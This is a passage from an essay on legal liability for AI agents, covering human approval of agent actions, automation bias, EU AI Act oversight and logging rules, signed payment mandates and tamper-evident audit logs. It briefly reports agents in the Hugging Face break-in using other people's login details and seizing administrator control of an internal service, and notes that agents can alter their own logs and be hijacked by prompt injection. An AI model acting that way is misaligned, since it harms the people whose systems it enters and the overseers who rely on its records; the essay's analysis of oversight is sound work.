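A more basic problem with the veto setting is that silence does not prove that anybody made a decision. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man wrote to his nephew that he would consider the nephew's horse his if he heard no more about it. The court held that the nephew's silence had not created a contract. The comparison is limited because an employee may have a duty to read his employer's messages, and one who ignores them may be careless, like the Borstal officers who went to bed. But if the agent sends its message to a shared inbox at 5:50 on a Friday, people may not see it. If nobody does,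 the developer has no informed human decision to rely on, and the company has to explain why it let the agent treat silence as permission.

If an approval does not meet the conditions, the person who gave it may deserve little blame, but others may deserve more. The facilities company decided who would review the requests, how many he would receive and what would happen if he refused. The developer may have decided what the requests looked like.

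### How people approve in practice

People who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much, which is called automation bias. They may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that training does not remove the bias.

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people generally cannot do this job. Green also found that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials and vendors can point to the human who is supposedly in charge. Some policies call for "meaningful" oversight by people with the competence and authority to override the algorithm. This rules out the most obvious rubber-stamping, but even a competent person may not notice a mistake.

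His evidence comes mainly from algorithms that advise officials, for example by predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, now provide more direct evidence about human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

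The 97% figure alone does not prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. To find out whether users notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

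An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had missed, so adding them to it would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught to 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in these results because it was about to replace most approval requests with the automated check. The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. An employee who knows that a mistake could cost $400,000 might be more careful. But the decline during a session would be worrying however careful the person was, and it fits other evidence about repeated requests.

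*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, an agent may ask to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. The employee who sees "Switch off C14?" also has too little information to judge the request.

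People who approve everything do not always trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes some repeated approvals to tiredness and pressure to deliver work. That pressure can make it hard to refuse even if no manager ever punishes a refusal, because each refusal delays the employee's own work.

Someone who switches approvals off may still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than other users. They may have found it more useful to watch the whole task than to approve each step. In the warehouse, though, watching would help only if somebody was there when the agent cut the circuit.

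### Thirty mistakes with a name on them

Suppose the facilities company uses its agent in many buildings and employs one reviewer, who receives 300 requests in an eight-hour shift. If he takes no breaks, he has

28,800 seconds ÷ 300 = 96 seconds

for each request. That may be enough to read a short message and look at a plan of the building, but not to telephone a tenant.

Over 250 working days, he answers 75,000 requests. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, that is 75 harmful requests. If he catches 60% of them, he stops 45 and approves the other 30. If he missed harmful actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, he would approve about 65 of the 75.

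A harmful request reaches the reviewer only about once every three working days. If he approved everything without reading it, he would be right 99.9% of the time, so his everyday experience gives him almost no reason to slow down. His manager might even take the high approval rate as proof that the agent is reliable.

One of the 30 approvals spoils the vaccines. The tenant could claim that the reviewer was careless and that the company is vicariously liable for his mistake. But if a conscientious person doing that job would miss two in five harmful requests, the reviewer may have taken reasonable care, in which case the claim would fail.

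The tenant has a better claim based on the company's own carelessness. The company chose the workload and could have worked out with simple arithmetic that some harmful requests would get through. It still left out a $150 lockout that would have worked as well on the 300th request as on the first. The reviewer stopped 45 harmful actions, which is a real benefit, but that would not excuse leaving out the lockout.

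### The nearest human

The reviewer may still become a moral crumple zone, taking most of the blame because his name is on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who absorbs the blame instead protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but others had designed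 the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started it.

Elish also discusses a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' complaints of pain. The accidents became widely known only after months of investigation, and newspapers blamed the computer.

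This comparison suggests that an approval step could increase the risk to operators. It gives them just enough information to make the mistake look like theirs, and it produces a record that the company can show reporters the same day. Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber crash, which Elish also discusses, was in a similar position.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few well-known accidents cannot establish how often the pattern occurs. Carro and Lagnado's participants did not follow this pattern when they blamed the AI more than Henry Brown. But he was not supervising the AI and had approved nothing, so an experiment that added a hurried click on "yes" to his story would be a better test.

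### What European law requires of overseers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider, which is usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

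These duties match several of the conditions for a real approval. An overseer with authority can refuse, and one with competence and support is more likely to understand what he is refusing. Under the Act, providers are also expected to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. That is sensible, but awareness will not be enough if Green is right about training.

The Act does not generally require a human to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

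None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates to 8 July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products, such as lifts. The amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but the Commission may limit some duties where the rules for a product already give equal protection.

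The freezer agent would probably not be high-risk. Under the amended Act, a system used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Even a safety component is high-risk only in certain products and kinds of infrastructure, and a privately run warehouse is unlikely to be among them. So the company would have to decide for itself when its agent should ask for approval.

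### Asking less often

Singapore has published more practical advice on that decision. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the government launched the framework in January 2026. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is non-binding guidance from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. It recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and lets users add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price.

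IMDA advises companies to keep requests short while making the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, a company might require a written reason before anyone can approve or reject. The company should also track how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they answer, because very few rejections or very fast answers may mean nobody is really checking. IMDA gives the example of Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. A request written that way might read: "C14 runs constantly and may supply a fridge or freezer. Switching it off could spoil the contents."

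IMDA suggests denying the agent permission by default if the supervisor cannot be reached, whereas the veto setting lets the agent proceed unless the supervisor objects.

If the company sent the reviewer only ten requests a day, he would have 48 minutes for each and could easily call the tenant. People may also pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This comparison is only suggestive, because a user may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

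Developers can reduce the number of approval requests in several ways. Letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut requests by 84%, according to Anthropic's own figures, cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026). This is safe only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly, which the Hugging Face incident showed can be difficult. Another method is to let software judge the risk of each action and stop only the dangerous ones. The same paper reported no known product that used such screening, but the automated check that Anthropic made the default in August is close to this. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

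All these methods depend on somebody recognising in advance which actions are serious. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends considering reversibility, but in the warehouse that could be misleading. Switching off a circuit looks reversible because anyone can switch it back on. But switching off C14 could permanently spoil the vaccines that depend on it, and the agent has no information about that connection. A safer rule would require approval before switching off any circuit whose purpose nobody has recorded.

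Selective approval also changes who answers for mistakes. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer 90% of the year's 75 harmful requests and, with more time, he catches 90% of those. About seven harmful actions get past him and another seven or eight never reach him, so roughly 14 go through instead of 30. No reviewer approved the actions the filter let through. If one of them spoils the vaccines, the tenant would have to examine who chose the filter, who tested it and who decided that C14 did not need a human's approval. If the developer had made the filter the default, it could hardly blame the reviewer for not stopping an action its software never showed him.

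## What must a record show to prove who decided what?

The tenant would need the facilities company's records, and perhaps the developer's, to find out who chose the filter, who tested it and who exempted C14 from approval. In a civil claim, the tenant must prove that somebody's carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. A judge who is willing to hold a company responsible for what its AI agent did may still dismiss the claim if nobody can show what the agent did or who was running it.

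The Law Commission says a victim may have to prove why a system produced a particular output. This usually requires an expensive expert, and the developer may withhold the data the expert needs, claiming it is a trade secret. In *State v Loomis* (2016), a man challenged a sentence that a Wisconsin judge had based partly on a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its method secret. The challenge failed, partly because the score used public data and the man's own answers. One appeal judge remarked that people had often asked how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

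A tenant who has lost $400,000 might pay for an expert. Jake Moffatt, who won $812.02 from Air Canada, could not sensibly have hired one, but he didn't need to because the chatbot's words were available to read.

### Seventeen thousand events and no name

Hugging Face had the opposite problem in July 2026. It had recorded more than 17,000 events during the break-in but could not tell whose agents had caused them. Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, highlights the five days between Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and OpenAI's public statement on 21 July that the models were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had correctly suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but his suspicion would not have been enough to win a lawsuit.

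Cameron points out that a victim may have to notify customers, insurers and the police before it knows whether the intruder was a criminal gang, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test. In Hugging Face's case, that information was in OpenAI's records. If OpenAI had deleted those records, or had never connected them with the news of the intrusion, Hugging Face might now have a detailed account of what happened but not know whom to sue.

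An audit log records, as events happen, what an agent was told, what it was allowed to do, what it did and who approved it. The Hugging Face case suggests that the organisation running an agent has to keep this log, because the victim's records may stop at the point where the agent entered.

### What the log should hold

Each item in a useful log helps to answer a different legal question:

| What the log records | Question it helps to answer |
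|---|---|
| The instruction and goal, in the user's own words | Was this act within the task? |
| The permissions, and who granted them | Who gave the agent authority, and how much? |
| Each action, with its time | Did the agent's act cause the loss? |
| Warnings, and who saw them | Could somebody have foreseen the harm? |
| Approvals, with exactly what the approver saw | What did the approver know? |
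| The model version and settings, with every change | Does the developer or the deployer have to explain the mistake? |

The last item could settle the dispute in which the company and the developer each blamed the other for removing the freezer from a list of protected circuits. Suppose the company used the approve setting and kept this log, in which FM-07 is the agent and R2 is the employee who reviews its requests:

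| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:12 | Energy manager instructs FM-07: "Cut the energy bill." |
| 2 March, 09:15 | Energy manager allows FM-07 to switch circuits after approval, except protected ones. Protected: C14. |
| 6 March, 23:40 | Developer replaces version 4.1 with 4.2. Protected before: C14. Protected after: none. |
| 6 March, 23:41 | Developer emails energy manager: "Update complete. Please check your settings." Email unopened. |
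| 9 March, 14:03:10 | FM-07 asks R2: "Switch off C14? Saves $30 a month." Hidden under "details": "C14 draws power day and night." |
| 9 March, 14:03:14 | R2 clicks "yes" without opening "details". This is R2's 220th request of the shift. |
| 9 March, 14:03:15 | FM-07 switches off C14. Meter reads zero. |
| 10 March, 08:30 | Tenant reports that the freezer is warm. |

The tenant's lawyer could read this in five minutes without an expert. The developer has the most to explain, because its update removed the protection. It could point to its email, but "please check your settings" does not clearly warn a customer that a safeguard is gone. R2 had four seconds and no information about what C14 supplied, so it is hard to argue that R2's "yes" was informed.

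The freezer might already have been warm at 14:03, as may have happened at Rensselaer before the cleaner touched the breaker. Only a temperature record from the freezer itself could rule that out.

Many real logs would leave out the most useful lines. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs usually cover inputs, outputs, times, software versions, errors and the agent's use of tools. Such logs would show that C14 was switched, but perhaps not what R2 saw. The paper proposes also recording each transfer of authority, each point at which a human could intervene, and who owned the final decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* criticises companies for offering an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It says the real evidence is a named reviewer, that person's power to decide, and what happened when the system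 behaved abnormally.

### Identifiers and signatures

"FM-07" is an agent identifier, a name that lets people connect an action with a particular agent and its principal. The name alone proves little, because any other program could use it. A digital signature makes the name harder to fake. The owner signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

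The company could use its own key to sign a delegation such as "FM-07 may switch circuits C1 to C13 until 31 March". The building's control system would check the delegation before obeying FM-07, and would refuse to switch off C14. After an accident, the delegation would be evidence of what the company had allowed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that disputes over purchases will begin with whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it. The answer can be unclear when the instruction leaves the agent some discretion, as "order my regular grocery order every Sunday" does.

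Payment companies have taken signed delegation furthest. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for logging in securely, is now developing standards from it and from a similar Mastercard system. Suppose the energy manager wants the agent to buy 20 lamps for at most $200 while he is away. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

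1. The agent repeats back what it is going to buy, and the manager confirms it on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The manager signs two "open" mandates, one limiting what the agent may buy and one limiting how much it may spend and how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them.
3. A shop signs the final basket and price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key.
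5. The shop checks the basket and the payment firms check the payment, each against the manager's limits, and they return signed receipts.

If the agent buys the lamps for $190, the manager will find it very hard to deny that he authorised the purchase. If it tries to spend $2,000, the payment firms should refuse. A firm that pays anyway has a signed record of the limit it ignored.

| Tool | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
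|---|---|---|
| Signed agent identifier | Which agent sent a request | That anybody authorised the request |
| Signed delegation | That the holder of a key allowed certain actions, within certain limits | That this person understood what might go wrong |
| Signed payment mandate | What the user allowed, what the agent bought, and whether they match | That the purchase was sensible, or who must bear the loss if it was not |

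AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a stranger hijacks an agent with hidden instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. The signed limits cap the loss but do not stop the agent from making a bad choice within them. If a stranger tricked an agent into buying $190 worth of useless lamps within those limits, all the signatures would still be valid.

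The protocol also doesn't set how long anybody must keep the mandates, or how one agent should pass its authority to another, which matters if an agent splits a task among thousands of subagents. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* adds that AP2 doesn't verify who the agent is. A separate Visa system does that by signing the agent's identity into its web requests. According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, how the shop, the card issuer and the agent platform should divide a loss is still largely unresolved, except in straightforward cases of fraud. The mandates can be used as evidence under whatever rule the payment networks eventually choose.

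Identifiers would probably not have helped Hugging Face much. OpenAI's agents got in partly by using other people's login details, and an intruder has no reason to identify itself. A website could turn away every agent without a signed identifier, but an agent using a stolen password may look like the password's owner.

### How long European companies must keep logs

Article 12 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it after sale. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must also log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match, and which people verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not expressly require the log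 to identify the human who approved a decision.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the same minimum for providers.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the regulation postponing the duties for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026, days before those duties were due to start. The logging duties will therefore start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, the same dates as the oversight duties. Even then, the logging duties would probably not cover the freezer agent.

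Six months is also much shorter than the time people have to sue. In England, a tenant normally has six years to bring a negligence claim for damaged goods. A company that keeps its logs for only six months could delete them long before it hears from the tenant's lawyer.

### When the developer keeps the evidence to itself

The European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and does more for people who lack evidence. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It would help the family whose agent switched off their kitchen freezer, but not the vaccine tenant.

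Suppose the family can show that the freezer lost power at three in the morning, an hour after the developer updated the agent. If that makes the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets while the evidence is in use, so they are not automatically a reason to refuse. It can also order the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. The developer can ask for the family's evidence in return.

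The family must still prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations:

- It presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
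- It presumes either or both if the evidence is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the family shows that what it wants the court to presume is at least likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log entry showing that somebody in the house pressed the switch. Without a log, it may have no rebuttal, so the presumptions give developers a better reason to keep logs than a general duty that hardly anybody checks.

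The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that deleted its logs last year might argue that it has nothing to disclose. The family could then fall back on the presumption for excessive difficulty, but the directive mentions technical and scientific complexity as the main reason for that presumption, and a missing file involves neither. Courts will have to decide whether the presumption also applies when the difficulty comes from deleted logs.

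They may not all decide the same way. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Finland and Sweden were proposing tests that are easier to meet than "excessive difficulties". Those tests may or may not be lawful, because the directive mostly forbids countries to set rules more or less generous than its own. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill.

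The AI Liability Directive, a proposal to ease the burden of proof in claims based on carelessness, would have been more useful to the vaccine tenant, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law after the summer's incidents, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament is divided over bringing one back.

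English judges have an old rule for missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. Because the goldsmith did not produce the stones, the court told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. A judge might similarly assume the worst about a log that the facilities company had destroyed to avoid a claim, but would have less reason to if the company had deleted it under an ordinary six-month policy before anybody complained.

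### What happened and why

Logs are better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. The sample log shows that FM-07 switched off C14 at 14:03:15, but not why it picked that circuit. The company could ask the agent, which might answer that C14 looked like a heater somebody had left on. The Law Commission warns that such answers are "not necessarily reliable", because the model generates them in the same way as any other output. Notes the agent wrote while working are somewhat better evidence, because it wrote them before anyone complained, but they too may omit the deciding factor.

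In negligence, the tenant does not have to prove why the agent acted if it can prove that a lockout would have stopped the agent regardless. A record of what information the agent had is often more useful than a record of its reasons. For example, if the log contains the photograph of the "Cold store" label that the agent received that morning, the parties know that the warning was available to it. The agent's reasons matter when the parties disagree about whether a different instruction would have changed its behaviour. Engineers can sometimes test that by running the same version again with the new instruction, but only if the company kept a record of the version, the settings and the inputs. Even then, the agent may behave differently on each run, so the result would be a probability.

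### Keeping the log honest

An agent with control of a computer can alter the records on it. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal services, so a log stored there would have been poor evidence. It is safest to store the log where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

The company can also make tampering visible by including in each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anybody who changes the 23:40 entry then has to recalculate every later code. The company could still do that, or replace the whole log, but if it sends each day's final code to its insurer or the tenant, the recipient can prove any later change to the entries up to that point. None of this helps if an entry was false from the start.

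A complete log would also intrude on people's privacy. It might hold tenants' letters, the energy manager's private remarks, and a second-by-second record of how fast R2 works. Data protection law takes precedence over the AI Act's six-month minimum, and it generally requires companies to keep no more personal information than they need, for no longer than they need it. AP2 handles a similar conflict by splitting the record. The shop receives the mandate about the goods, the payment firms receive the mandate about the money, and a shared code lets someone link the two in a dispute. The facilities company could similarly keep records of circuit changes, permissions and approvals for six years, but delete the contents of tenants' letters after a few weeks unless something goes wrong.

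### Evidence for the other side

A company may hesitate to write down what it knows, because claimants can use its records too. Cameron cites OpenAI's statement about the July break-in, in which OpenAI predicts that such intrusions will become more common as models improve. Claimants could quote that prediction after a second intrusion. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, still advises companies to document their controls, because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

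That advice is uncomfortable for a careless company. If its log records that the agent switched off a kitchen fridge during a trial in January and that the energy manager read the report, the tenant has most of what it needs to prove negligence. The company would have been better off in court without the entry, unless the judge suspected it of hiding something. But the entry might also have led someone to fit a $150 lockout in February.

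The careful company has much more to lose by keeping no record. Its defence depends on the precautions it took, such as asking the tenants which equipment must stay on. Two years later, the employee who asked them may have left, and the company will need the log to prove that it asked.
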